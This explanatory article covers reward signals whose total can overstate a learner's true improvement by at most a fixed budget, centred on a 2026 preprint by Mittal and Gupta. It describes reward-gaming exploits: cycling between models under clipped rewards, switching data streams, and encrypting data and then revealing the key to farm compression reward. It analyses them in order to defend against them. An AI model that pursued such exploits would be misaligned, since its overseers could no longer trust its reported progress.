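# Budgeted Goodhart resistance: bounding how far measured reward can exceed true improvement

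## How measured progress can overstate true progress

A reward signal has budgeted Goodhart resistance if the total reward a learning system collects can never exceed the system's real improvement by more than a fixed amount, called the false-positive budget. Mittal and Gupta defined the property in a June 2026 preprint about machine-learning systems that earn reward for getting better at prediction. They found that the budget is zero when the reward measures the signed change over a whole fixed population of test cases, and twice the worst sampling error when it measures the change over only a finite sample of them.

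Measured progress can overstate true progress because a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once someone optimises it (Goodhart's law). A school that drills its pupils on last year's exam paper will raise their marks faster than their knowledge.

Language models now help improve themselves by rewriting their prompts and tools, and sometimes the data and feedback used to train them. The improvement loop keeps the changes that score well. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, coded the full text of 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Only 60% report a test on tasks that were not used to choose which changes to keep, and in a random sample that a human coded independently, the share was 45%. For the other studies, readers have little way to tell how much of the reported gain is limited to the test used to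 choose the changes.

### Loss, audit distribution and panel

A loss measures how badly a model did on a test case, so lower is better. The most important loss here is log-loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer. With base-2 logarithms, log-loss is measured in bits. A model loses 1 bit if it gave the correct answer a probability of one half, 3 bits if it gave it one eighth, and nothing if it gave it a probability of 1.

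Log-loss in bits is also, up to rounding, the length of the code that a good coding scheme gives to the event that happened. Such a scheme gives short codes to events with a high predicted probability and long codes to the rest. A model that predicts better therefore compresses better, so people in this field can treat "compression progress" and "a fall in log-loss" as the same thing.

Improvement has to be improvement on something. The audit distribution, written Q, is the fixed distribution of test cases that settles the matter, for instance all the puzzles that a certain generator can produce, each with its probability. A model's true audit loss is its expected loss over the whole of Q. With θ for the model and ℓ(θ, z) for its loss on test case z:

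E(θ) = the expected value of ℓ(θ, z) when z comes from Q

Usually nobody can compute E, because Q contains far too many cases. What people do is draw n cases z₁, …, zₙ from Q and take the average:

Ê(θ) = (1/n) · [ℓ(θ, z₁) + … + ℓ(θ, zₙ)]

These n cases are the panel, and Ê is the panel loss. For a single model that someone picked before drawing the panel, Ê is a fair estimate of E, and its error shrinks as n grows.

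A model's score on a panel of questions can overstate its true score when the same panel was used to choose the model. Suppose 1,000 models guess at random on 100 true-or-false questions. Each has a true score of 50%, but the best of them will get around 66 right. If someone picks that model for its score and then reports the score, the extra 16 points are luck, even if nobody cheated and the questions are excellent. Training on reward constantly selects for measured score in the same way, and does so more effectively than a person choosing from a list.

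### Compression progress as a reward

The idea of rewarding improvement comes from research on artificial curiosity, where a designer wants an agent to explore even though the environment itself provides little reward. Jürgen Schmidhuber's first curious agents, from 1990, earned reward in proportion to the prediction error of their world model, the part of the system that forecasts the next observation. In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, Schmidhuber (1991) pointed out that if the environment contains real randomness, such an agent will stay near it and keep earning reward forever while its world model learns nothing.

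Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) prove a case of this in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* An agent faces a machine with an alarm that may ring once, after an unknown delay, or never. At startup the agent makes one permanent choice. It can play with a display of random digits and colours whose rule it already knows, or it can inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves the display off. They tested two rewards for unpredictability, one of which is the log-loss of the agent's own forecast. Under both, however future reward is discounted, the policies that earn the most reward are exactly those that never inspect.

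Schmidhuber's remedy in 1991 was to pay for the change in reliability instead of the error. A second network, the confidence module, learns to estimate how wrong the world model will be in a given situation. After each step both networks adapt, and the reward is the amount by which the estimated error has moved. The agent maximises the expected discounted sum of "positive or negative changes in prediction reliability", so a loss of reliability costs it something. Noise stops paying, because the world model never gets better at it. In a simulated world of 100 states, with reactions partly random and partly deterministic, the world model's error on the deterministic part fell up to ten times faster than under random search. (The 1991 paper in Mittal and Gupta's own reference list is a different one by the same author, which still paid for prediction error. A reader tracing the idea wants *Curious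 Model-Building Control Systems*.)

The version in terms of compression is easiest to find in a later paper. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, has the agent store its entire history h of actions and observations while a compressor keeps trying to shorten it. Write C(p, h) for the number of bits that compressor p needs for that history. When the agent replaces an old compressor with a new one, its reward is the number of bits saved:

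reward = C(p_old, h) − C(p_new, h)

He insists that both compressors be run on the same data, since otherwise a stretch of history that is easier to compress would look like learning. Under this rule, a dark room earns no reward because it is already as compressible as it will get, and a screen of white noise earns none because it never becomes compressible.

The history so far is a sample that the agent's own actions helped to choose, so this reward can overstate true progress even though the agent seems to earn bits only when it has learned something. Schmidhuber explicitly relies on the assumption that, in realistic worlds, a better explanation of the past can only help to predict the future. His full scheme has some protection against rote learning, because it counts the length of the program that reproduces the history, and a program that stores everything verbatim saves no bits.

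A neural network scored by log-loss need not have that protection. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) gives a common form of the reward, for an agent that took action a in state s′ and arrived in state s:

reward = log p(s | s′, a, new model) − log p(s | s′, a, old model)

The new model has already trained on the transition used to calculate its reward. A network that memorised this one transition would receive the full reward even if its other predictions did not improve.

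### The paper by Mittal and Gupta

Mittal and Gupta asked when a reward for compression progress is credible and how much it can mislead. They propose measuring progress on a sealed audit instead of the agent's own history. The agent cannot inspect, select or alter a sealed audit, and learns about it only through permitted score releases.

The paper is a two-author preprint, accompanied by code and a proof in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer checks step by step. It seems to have only one version, dated 9 June 2026, and no published review or reply is known as of early October.

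How much the lack of peer review matters depends on which part of the paper one uses. The Lean proof covers the accounting, including the step from sampling error to budget. It omits the statistical argument for the likely size of the sampling error, but that argument is standard. The mathematics is also short enough to check by hand, so the lack of referees is a smaller worry than it would be for a long proof. The experiments deserve more caution. Mittal and Gupta ran them on synthetic grid puzzles, and independent replications would be welcome. They describe the result as a condition on measurement, not a guarantee of safety.

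### Reward excess and the false-positive budget

Suppose a learner passes through a sequence of models θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_T and receives reward r_t for the step from θ_{t−1} to θ_t. Its true improvement over T steps is the fall in true audit loss, E(θ₀) − E(θ_T). The reward excess at horizon T is whatever the learner received beyond that:

excess(T) = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T) − (E(θ₀) − E(θ_T))

A reward signal is Γ-Goodhart-resistant if excess(T) ≤ Γ for every horizon T and every admissible trajectory. An admissible trajectory is any sequence of models from the reachable class, which contains every model the learner could end up with, given everything it might be told. The number Γ is the false-positive budget.

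The budget must hold for every trajectory and every T, which is a stronger requirement than correlation with learning. Imagine a signal that pays the exact true improvement at each step plus a constant bonus of 0.01 bits. Across steps, it correlates perfectly with learning, because adding a constant does not change a correlation. Yet the excess is 0.01 · T, which exceeds any fixed Γ once T is large enough. After 1,000 steps, the learner has collected 10 bits more than its true improvement. If its log-loss started at 2 bits, that improvement could not be more than 2 bits, since log-loss cannot fall below zero. Correlation is also an average over the observed runs, so it can be high even if the signal fails on unusual trajectories. The budget has to hold on those too, and a strong optimiser is good at finding them.

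In another sense, Goodhart resistance is a weak requirement, because it limits only overstatement. Suppose the loss always lies between 0 and R, and the reward is always zero. In the worst case, the model's loss rises from 0 to R and the reward stays at zero when it should have been −R. The excess is R, so the signal is R-Goodhart-resistant. A signal that always gives −1 per step also passes. A small budget therefore limits how much the signal can overstate progress, but doesn't guarantee that it will show any progress or guide the learner anywhere useful. Viteri and colleagues show that even some rewards for information gain can guide a learner badly, because the policies that maximize them gather worse evidence than an available alternative. Mittal and Gupta use the audited reward to certify progress and a separate scheduler to decide what to practise.

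The definition is also relative to Q. If the audit distribution leaves out something people care about, a learner can have zero excess and still disappoint them.

### A small example

Suppose a payer rewards the fall in panel loss, and that the losses, in bits, come out as follows.

| | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel loss | 2.1 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| True audit loss | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
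| Gap between the two | 0.1 | 0.3 | |

The learner receives a reward of 0.9 for a true improvement of 0.5, so the excess is 0.4. The model's typical (geometric-mean) probability for the right answer actually rose from 25% to about 35%, while the panel shows a rise from about 23% to about 44%.

The excess is the sum of the two gaps, 0.1 + 0.3, because both errors inflated the measured improvement. The panel overstated the old model's loss by 0.1 and understated the new model's by 0.3. Errors in the same direction would have offset each other. If the panel loss had gone from 1.7 to 1.2, with the same true losses, the panel would have understated both losses by 0.3 and the reward would have equaled the true improvement.

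The payer sees only the first row of the table, so they cannot compute the excess, but they may have a limit on the gaps between panel loss and true audit loss. The uniform deviation, Δ, is the largest such gap across a class of models, here the reachable class. Suppose Δ is 0.3. At worst, the panel overstates the old model's loss by 0.3 and understates the new model's loss by 0.3, which makes the budget 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. The actual excess of 0.4 is within this budget.

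With a budget of 0.6 bits, the payer can conclude from a reward of 0.9 that the true audit loss fell by at least 0.3 bits. A reward of 0.5 would not show that the loss fell at all, since the model could have become up to 0.1 bits worse.

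## Rewarding the signed change in one fixed loss

In the example above, the excess of 0.4 bits came entirely from the gaps between panel loss and true audit loss. A payer who could measure the true audit loss directly would face no such gaps. Suppose that they can, and that after each step they pay the learner the fall in that loss:

r_t = E(θ_{t−1}) − E(θ_t)

When the loss rises, r_t is negative and the learner loses reward equal to the increase. This is signed progress, and Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, prove that its false-positive budget is zero. Whoever assigns the reward can rarely measure E exactly, but the exact case is worth settling first because several common mistakes in reward design do harm even when the measurement is perfect, and a larger panel would not fix them.

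### Why the total reward equals the improvement

Start by writing out the total reward over T steps:

r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T = [E(θ₀) − E(θ₁)] + [E(θ₁) − E(θ₂)] + … + [E(θ_{T−1}) − E(θ_T)]

Every model between the first and the last appears twice, with a minus sign where a step ends and a plus sign where the next step begins. Put each pair together:

= E(θ₀) + [E(θ₁) − E(θ₁)] + … + [E(θ_{T−1}) − E(θ_{T−1})] − E(θ_T)

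Each bracket is zero, which leaves:

= E(θ₀) − E(θ_T)

That is the true improvement, so excess(T) = 0 for every T and Γ = 0. Mathematicians call such a sum telescoping.

The proof makes no assumption about how the learner got from one model to the next. The learner might have trained honestly, changed its weights at random, or searched for a way to cheat with full knowledge of the reward rule. The proof also uses no probability, so the result holds for every trajectory, not just typical ones.

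In this example, a learner's loss falls from 2.0 bits to 1.6, rises to 1.9, then falls to 1.5. The last column shows what the learner would receive under clipping, which replaces negative rewards with zero.

| Step | Loss before | Loss after | Signed reward | Clipped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.9 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Whole run | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

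The signed total is 0.5, which is the true improvement. It would be 0.5 for any path the loss took from 2.0 to 1.5.

Mittal and Gupta list three conditions for their theorem: one fixed loss, signed accounting and a lower bound on the loss. The fixed loss matters because E(θ₁) has to be the same number at the end of step 1 and at the start of step 2, or the pair doesn't cancel. Signed accounting keeps the −0.3 in the sum. The lower bound plays no part in the identity. It limits how much the learner can ever collect:

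r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T ≤ E(θ₀) − E_min

For log-loss on discrete answers, E_min can be set to zero. Some losses have no lower bound. For example, log-loss on a continuous quantity uses probability densities, which can be arbitrarily large. The total reward could then grow without limit, but all of it would still correspond to real improvement on the audit.

### Clipping, and the bicycle that rode in circles

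A designer might clip negative rewards to zero because it seems that a progress bonus should never be negative. In the table, the clipped total is 0.3 too high because clipping ignores the 0.3 rise in loss in step 2. In any run, each step's clipped reward equals its signed reward plus any rise in loss in that step, so the clipped total is too high by the sum of all the rises, and that sum has no upper bound.

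Mittal and Gupta give the counterexample of a learner that alternates between two models, a and b, where a has the lower loss. Moving from a to b earns zero, and moving back earns E(b) − E(a). If the losses are 1.6 and 1.9 bits, each round trip earns 0.3 bits. After 1,000 round trips, the learner has earned 300 bits by repeatedly forgetting and relearning the same thing, and its model is the one it started with.

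They also made models cycle in this way in an experiment with 20 random seeds, measuring loss in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The clipped reward averaged 1.417 nats, which suggested steady progress, but the signed reward averaged −0.072 nats, meaning the models had become slightly worse. The clipped reward exceeded the signed reward in every seed. Because they imposed the cycle, the experiment confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show that a learner would discover the cycle by itself.

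Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first attempts, according to their account as quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, they gave the agent a bonus whenever it got closer to the goal and deducted nothing when it moved further off. The agent rode around the starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, earning reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and losing none on the rest.

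Klassen reduces the problem to a short row of positions, where each move earns −1 and reaching the goal earns 100. If every move towards the goal also earns a bonus of 3, a move forward earns 2 and a move back earns −1. Going back and forth then earns 1 per round trip, so a learner that never reaches the goal can collect more reward than one that does. Subtracting 3 for every move away from the goal fixes this, because a round trip then earns 2 − 4 = −2, the same as it did without the bonus.

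Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general theorem about reward shaping, the practice of adding extra reward to guide a learner. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. For a move from s to s′, the extra reward is:

F(s, s′) = g · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here g is the discount factor, by which the learner multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay. Extra reward of this form never changes which policies are optimal. Other forms can, unless the designer knows more about the environment, and Ng and colleagues trace some well-known "bugs" in shaping to these other forms.

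Signed audit progress is the special case where g is 1, the states are models and the potential is minus the audit loss, so F = E(old model) − E(new model). Mittal and Gupta call the audit loss a potential, but they don't cite the work on shaping, which contains the best real example of the failure they prove for clipping.

The choice of potential matters much more in an audit than in shaping. In shaping, rewards based on the potential are added to a separate, real reward. Every undiscounted run ends in the same final state, so the added rewards sum to the same amount whatever the learner does. A poor potential can therefore slow learning but can't change the goal. In an audit, the potential determines the whole reward and runs end with different models, so a learner rewarded for reducing the wrong loss will get better at the wrong thing.

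To avoid negative rewards, a designer can reward the model only when its loss reaches a new low, by the amount it falls below the previous low. Mittal and Gupta don't discuss this option, but it is safer than clipping. The total reward is the starting loss minus the lowest loss so far. If the model later gets worse, the total exceeds its net improvement by the difference between its current loss and its lowest, but this excess can't be larger than the range of the loss, however long the run lasts.

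### Scoring progress on the learner's own data

A learner that chooses or generates its own training data often gets its score on that same data, which researchers call its stream. Write L(θ, P_t) for the average loss of model θ on the data P_t that the learner has at step t. The reward is:

r_t = L(θ_{t−1}, P_t) − L(θ_t, P_t)

This looks careful. The payer keeps negative values, and both models face the same data within each step, as Schmidhuber required. But the data change between steps, so the end of one step no longer cancels against the start of the next. Each change of data leaves this term in the total:

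L(θ_t, P_{t+1}) − L(θ_t, P_t)

The model is the same in both places, so the term is just how much harder the new data is for that model than the old. Whenever the learner moves to data on which it does worse, the total goes up by that difference.

Mittal and Gupta use a linear prediction problem with two coordinates to prove that stream progress can occur without audit progress. The audit loss depends only on coordinate 1 and the stream loss only on coordinate 2. A learner that improves coordinate 2 while coordinate 1 gets worse earns a positive reward at every step, even though its audit loss never improves.

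The stream in that construction can stay fixed, and the total reward then can't exceed the initial stream loss. If the learner can switch streams, this limit disappears. For example, a small model may have room for French or German but not both. Its loss is 1 bit on text in the language it currently holds and 3 bits on text in the other, so its loss on an audit with equal amounts of each is always 2 bits. The model starts with French, gets a reward of 2 bits for training on German, then gets 2 more for returning to French, and can repeat this forever. As with clipping, it is rewarded for relearning what it forgot. The forgetting isn't penalized because it happens on data that nobody is scoring at the time.

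In the corresponding experiment, with the stream's bias set to 0 or 0.5, the total stream reward was between 29.0 and 30.0, about 40 times the audit progress of between 0.72 and 0.74. At a bias of 1, audit progress was slightly negative. The experiments count every predicted probability below 0.01 as 0.01, which caps the loss at about 4.6 nats. If the stream totals are averages per test case, as the audit figures are, no model could improve by 29.

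The factor was already about 40 with no bias, so the learner's preference for convenient data can't be the main cause. Mittal and Gupta don't explain why the factor was so large. A likely reason is that a model's loss falls most on the examples it has just trained on, and some of this gain fades when it trains on others. Over 5,000 training steps, the usual length in their experiments, a surplus of 0.006 nats per step would be enough to produce the factor.

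### Encrypting data and revealing the key

The same leftover terms show what is wrong with rewarding an agent for compressing its own history. Schmidhuber's reward compares the old and new compressors on the history so far, but that history gets longer with every observation. Added up over the agent's life, the rewards come to:

total reward = (bits that each observation cost when it arrived, added together) − (bits that the whole history costs now)

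An agent that wants a large total should therefore look for data that are expensive on arrival and cheap later.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described how an agent could manufacture such data. MIRI's *AI Alignment*, the transcript of his 2016 talk, includes his account of an earlier exchange with Schmidhuber, who had proposed gains in compression as the one goal to give an advanced AI. Yudkowsky replied from the audience that the best way to pursue this goal would be to build a device that encrypts streams of 1s and 0s and then reveals the key. The stream looks random until the key arrives, so the agent has to store every digit, but it can then replace the whole stream with a short description. The New Atlantis (2009) covered Schmidhuber's talk on compression progress at that year's Singularity Summit, but the account of the exchange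 comes from Yudkowsky.

Looks's paper *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* describes a version of the objection and credits it to Steve Rayhawk. A generator turns a random seed of n bits into a sequence of 2ⁿ bits that looks random. The agent stores the sequence, then looks up the seed, after which it needs to keep only the seed and the generator's code. With a 20-bit seed, about a million stored bits shrink to 20 plus a fixed amount for the code. The agent can make the reward as large as it likes by using a longer seed.

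Whether this works depends on how the agent measures a program's complexity. If only length counts, the agent can write a short program that tries every seed until one matches the beginning of the sequence. It doesn't need to know the seed, so learning it brings no reward. If the measure also adds the logarithm of the running time, the seed is worth at most about log n bits. But Looks points out that the principle is for agents with limited computing power. They can't try every seed, so the objection holds for exactly the agents that someone might build.

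He suggests weighting data by their importance in advance, so that compressing a pseudorandom sequence earns no reward. A fixed audit distribution Q has a similar effect. Encrypting and decrypting data doesn't change the agent's audit loss unless Q happens to contain data that the key decrypts, and the agent can't influence Q.

### When the learner discounts later rewards

Reinforcement learning usually maximises a discounted sum, in which a reward counts for less the later it comes. Schmidhuber's 1991 curious agent did too. Mittal and Gupta prove their theorem only for the undiscounted sum. The derivation below needs only the rearrangement used in their proof, though it is not theirs.

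With a discount factor g between 0 and 1, the learner's total is:

D = r₁ + g·r₂ + g²·r₃ + … + g^(T−1)·r_T

Now put in r_t = E(θ_{t−1}) − E(θ_t) and collect the terms for each model. E(θ₁) appears with weight −1 from step 1 and +g from step 2, which makes −(1 − g). E(θ₂) gets −g and +g², which makes −(1 − g)·g. The pattern continues up to the last model, which appears only once:

D = E(θ₀) − [(1 − g)·E(θ₁) + (1 − g)·g·E(θ₂) + … + (1 − g)·g^(T−2)·E(θ_{T−1}) + g^(T−1)·E(θ_T)]

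The weights in the square brackets add up to 1, so the discounted total is the starting loss minus a weighted average of all the later losses. The excess is the final loss minus that average.

For the run in the table with g = 0.9, the total is 0.4 − 0.27 + 0.324 = 0.454, a little less than the true improvement of 0.5. The total exceeds the true improvement when a learner improves early and gets worse late. Suppose its loss drops from 2.0 to 1.0 in the first step, stays there, and returns to 2.0 in step 51. The gain counts in full, but the relapse is multiplied by 0.9⁵⁰, or about half a percent. The discounted total is therefore 0.995 bits, even though the model is no better than at the start.

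This failure is much milder than the one under clipping. Since the excess is the final loss minus an average of losses, it can't exceed the range of the loss. Discounting raises the budget from zero to at most that range, and repeating a cycle can't push it higher.

The payer can also add up the rewards separately, without discounting. This total equals the improvement exactly, even if the learner discounts when it decides what to do. But a learner that discounts still has reason to prefer quick gains that don't last.

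The discounted form of reward shaping doesn't solve this. It would give a reward of E(θ_{t−1}) − g·E(θ_t) at each step, and the discounted sum of these rewards is E(θ₀) − g^T·E(θ_T). Over a long run that sum approaches E(θ₀) whatever the learner does, so it provides no incentive to learn.

### Why noise can pay only a finite amount

Rewarding an agent for prediction error draws it towards pure randomness. In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) call this the noisy TV problem, after an agent that never leaves a screen of static.

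Signed progress avoids this because log-loss on random data has a floor. Suppose that for some input the true probability of answer y is q(y), and the model gives it p(y). The expected log-loss splits into two sums:

Σ q(y) · log(1/p(y)) = Σ q(y) · log(1/q(y)) + Σ q(y) · log(q(y)/p(y))

The first sum on the right is the entropy of the answer, the loss of an ideal predictor that knows the true probabilities. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), the additional loss that comes from using the wrong probabilities. KL is never negative, and it is zero only when the model's probabilities are exactly right. Averaged over inputs, this gives:

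log-loss = H(Y | X) + KL

H(Y | X) is the conditional entropy, the uncertainty about the answer Y that remains when one knows the input X. No model can get below it, so it can serve as E_min in the bound on total reward. For any component S of the audit, Mittal and Gupta obtain:

total signed progress on S ≤ E_S(θ₀) − H(Y | X)

A model that gives heads a probability of 90% on a fair coin has an expected loss of about 1.74 bits. The coin's entropy is 1 bit, so the total reward the model can get by learning that the coin is fair is at most 0.74 bits. If coin flips make up a quarter of the audit, they contribute at most a quarter of that amount. A prediction-error bonus would keep giving even a perfect model an average of 1 bit per flip, or 1,000 bits over 1,000 flips.

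The experiments use the capped loss, for which the entropy is only an approximate lower bound. The total is still finite because the capped loss can't go below zero.

### How the rewards compared in training

Signed progress gives little reward for noise, but it may still not help in deciding what to practise. Mittal and Gupta tested whether it does, using puzzles in which a model transforms one grid of coloured cells into another. They used 24 families of learnable puzzles and 8 families of pure noise, trained for 5,000 steps and repeated everything with 20 seeds.

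A scheduler chose which family to practise at each step. It kept a weight for every family and increased the weight when practice on that family earned reward, while giving each family some minimum share. Most runs differed only in the reward. Three others used no reward: uniform random sampling, a fixed rotation, and an oracle that skipped the families known to be noise.

The comparison included two curiosity bonuses. Random network distillation (RND) trains one network to imitate another whose weights are random and fixed. The bonus is the imitation error, which tends to be high for unfamiliar inputs. The intrinsic curiosity module (ICM) also rewards prediction error, but only in features that help infer the agent's action.

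| Reward or rule | Accuracy | Final loss (nats) | Share of practice spent on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.391 | 1.728 | 0 |
| Signed audit progress | 0.387 | 1.748 | 0.219 |
| Uniform sampling | 0.376 | 1.773 | 0.250 |
| RND | 0.371 | 1.751 | 0.251 |
| Fixed rotation | 0.371 | 1.778 | 0.250 |
| ICM | 0.347 | 1.808 | 0.179 |
| Prediction error | 0.338 | 1.845 | 0.504 |

With prediction error as the reward, half of the practice went to noise, as expected from the noisy TV argument. Signed audit progress came closest to the oracle, beating prediction error and ICM in all 20 seeds and RND in 17.

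The lead is narrow, as Mittal and Gupta acknowledge. Signed progress beat uniform sampling, a trivial baseline, by 0.011. With standard deviations of about 0.006 over 20 seeds, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. It covers roughly three quarters of the gap between uniform sampling and the oracle, but that gap is only 0.015, so the task left little room for any reward to improve on uniform sampling. On final loss, which the reward is supposed to reduce, signed progress and RND were nearly tied at 1.748 and 1.751.

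Mittal and Gupta's fallback claim is that signed progress stands out more reliably for how little practice it spends on noise. This is true in comparison with prediction error, but ICM spent even less practice on noise (0.179, against 0.219 for signed progress) and still had much lower accuracy. Evidently a scheduler must not only avoid noise but also choose well among the puzzles a model can learn.

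The comparison also favours signed progress. Signed progress is the only reward that uses test cases from the audit distribution, which give it information about the target that the curiosity bonuses lack. It also requires extra computation to evaluate those cases before and after every update, and the experiment equalized only the number of training steps, not total computation.

Any measure of progress is also limited as a guide for planning practice because, as Herrmann and Schmidhuber point out, it becomes available only after the learner has chosen what to work on and done the work. A scheduler can use past progress as a forecast, and they give some theoretical support for this. In their abstract model of compression, expected future progress on an object falls exponentially with the time since the last breakthrough. This is a reason to move practice away from a family that has stopped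 improving, but the result concerns idealised programs, not neural networks on grid puzzles.

### What a fall in log-loss measures

Herrmann and Schmidhuber call improvement on a chosen loss, such as a fall in log-loss, "learning progress". They reserve "compression progress" for a measure that also counts the bits needed to describe the model. The distinction matters less on a sealed audit, because stored training examples help only as far as they improve predictions on the audit.

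Log-loss can also fall without any answer changing. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, is right 70% of the time, and always gives its answer a probability of 99%. Its log-loss is about 2.0 bits, mostly from the 30% of answers that are wrong. If it keeps the same answers but lowers its stated probability to 70%, its loss falls to about 0.88 bits. It would earn 1.12 bits of reward with no change in accuracy.

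Mittal and Gupta produced this effect by temperature rescaling, which makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme without changing their order. Log-loss and calibration error changed, but accuracy did not change in any of the 20 seeds. As they acknowledge, this follows from the method and is not an empirical finding, because rescaling can't change which answer is most probable.

The reward in such a case contains no excess, since the audit loss really did fall. Whether whoever gives the reward benefits depends on what they need the model for. Better calibration greatly helps a doctor who acts on the model's stated probabilities, but it doesn't help someone who uses only the top answer.

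That second reward scheme could use the signed fall in error rate instead. The telescoping proof works for any number that is fixed for each model, so the budget would still be zero. However, error rate is a coarse signal. A model that raises the probability of the correct answer from 10% to 40% has learned something, but if another answer still has 45%, its error rate stays the same and it gets no reward.

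## Computing the budget for a finite panel

A payer who has only a finite panel can't pay the fall in true audit loss. They can pay the fall in panel loss:

r̂_t = Ê(θ_{t−1}) − Ê(θ_t)

No matter how many steps the learner takes, the total reward can then exceed the true improvement by at most 2Δ, where Δ is the uniform deviation over the reachable class. Mittal and Gupta prove this in a few lines. Most of the work in applying the bound is finding Δ.

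### Why the budget is 2Δ

The panel stays the same throughout, so each model has one fixed panel loss and the rewards telescope as before:

r̂₁ + r̂₂ + … + r̂_T = Ê(θ₀) − Ê(θ_T)

Both of these models belong to the reachable class, so neither panel loss is off by more than Δ:

Ê(θ₀) ≤ E(θ₀) + Δ

Ê(θ_T) ≥ E(θ_T) − Δ

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the theorem:

r̂₁ + r̂₂ + … + r̂_T ≤ E(θ₀) − E(θ_T) + 2Δ

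The panel's errors on the intermediate models cancel. With Δ = 0.3 bits, the theorem limits the overstatement of progress over a run of 100 steps to 0.6 bits, whereas it could reach 60 bits if every step could add its own error of 2Δ. The intermediate models must still belong to the class, because the payer may stop after any step, which would make the current model the last one.

As with the exact loss, the cancellation depends on using the same measure throughout. If the payer draws a new panel for every step, the differences between panels can add up over a long run.

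A coin-flip example shows that the factor of 2 can't be improved without further assumptions. The audit distribution is a fair coin. Model a gives heads a probability of 25% and model b gives it 75%, so both have a true audit loss of 1.21 bits. The panel consists of four flips, three of which came up heads. Its loss is 1.60 bits for a and 0.81 for b. A learner that moves from a to b therefore receives a reward of 0.79 bits, although its true loss hasn't changed. Each panel loss differs from the true loss by 0.396 bits, so Δ = 0.396 for this pair of models and the excess reward is exactly 2Δ.

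### What a reward above the budget certifies

Rearranging the theorem gives a rule for decisions:

true improvement ≥ total reward − 2Δ

If the total reward is more than 2Δ, the model has improved by at least the amount above 2Δ. If the total is below −2Δ, the model has got worse, by the same argument with the signs reversed. If the total is between these values, we can't tell whether the model has improved.

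The rule applies to the running total, so small gains can add up to a certified one. Suppose the budget is 0.94 nats and a learner gains 0.03 nats per step. No single step is large enough to certify an improvement, but after 50 steps the total is 1.5 nats, which certifies an improvement of at least 0.56 nats. The payer can check the total after every step without correcting for repeated checks, because Δ already covers every model at which the run could stop.

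You can check whether a panel is worth using by comparing the starting model's panel loss with the budget. Panel loss can't fall below zero, so the total reward can't exceed that starting loss. If the loss is 2 nats and the budget is 2.5, no run can earn enough reward to certify a true improvement.

### Finding Δ for a list of models

In the simplest case, someone lists N models before drawing the panel. Suppose the loss always lies between 0 and R, and the panel's n cases are independent draws from Q.

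For a single model, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a large error:

P(|Ê(θ) − E(θ)| > ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²/R²)

To see where this comes from, let Xᵢ be the model's loss on case i minus its true audit loss. Each Xᵢ averages zero and lies in a range of width R. For any s > 0, the expected value of exp(s·Xᵢ) is then at most exp(s²R²/8), a standard lemma. Because the cases are independent, these factors multiply, and the expected value of exp(s·(X₁ + … + Xₙ)) is at most exp(ns²R²/8). A positive quantity exceeds k times its expected value with a probability of at most 1/k, so:

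P(X₁ + … + Xₙ ≥ nε) ≤ exp(ns²R²/8 − snε)

Choosing s = 4ε/R² minimizes the right-hand side, giving exp(−2nε²/R²). The same bound holds for errors in the other direction, which accounts for the factor of 2 in front of the exponential.

The payer needs all N models to have small errors at once. The chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances (the union bound), so the chance of an error above ε anywhere on the list is at most 2N · exp(−2nε²/R²). Setting this equal to an acceptable failure probability δ and solving for ε gives:

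Δ = R · √(ln(2N/δ) / (2n))

With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the panel, no model on the list has an error larger than this.

Mittal and Gupta set a floor of 0.01 on probabilities in their experiments, so R = ln 100 = 4.605 nats. With δ = 0.05, the budgets 2Δ are as follows:

| Models on the list (N) | 512 cases | 5,000 cases | 50,000 cases | Cases needed for a budget of 0.1 nats |
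|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 19,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.94 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 45,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.20 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 74,000 |
| 10¹² | 1.61 | 0.52 | 0.16 | 133,000 |

Adding models to the list raises the budget slowly, because N appears inside a logarithm. Going from a thousand models to a million raises the budget by less than a third. Halving the budget takes four times as many cases. Requiring more confidence raises the budget only a little. With 1,000 models and 512 cases, lowering δ from 1 in 20 to 1 in 1,000 raises it from 0.94 to 1.10.

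Most of those experiments used 512 audit cases per puzzle family. With a list of 1,000 models, a panel of that size could not have certified the true progress of at most 0.74 nats seen in the comparison with stream rewards. Pooling the cases from all 24 learnable families gives 12,288 cases and a budget of about 0.19, which would be small enough to certify a gain of that size on the pooled audit.

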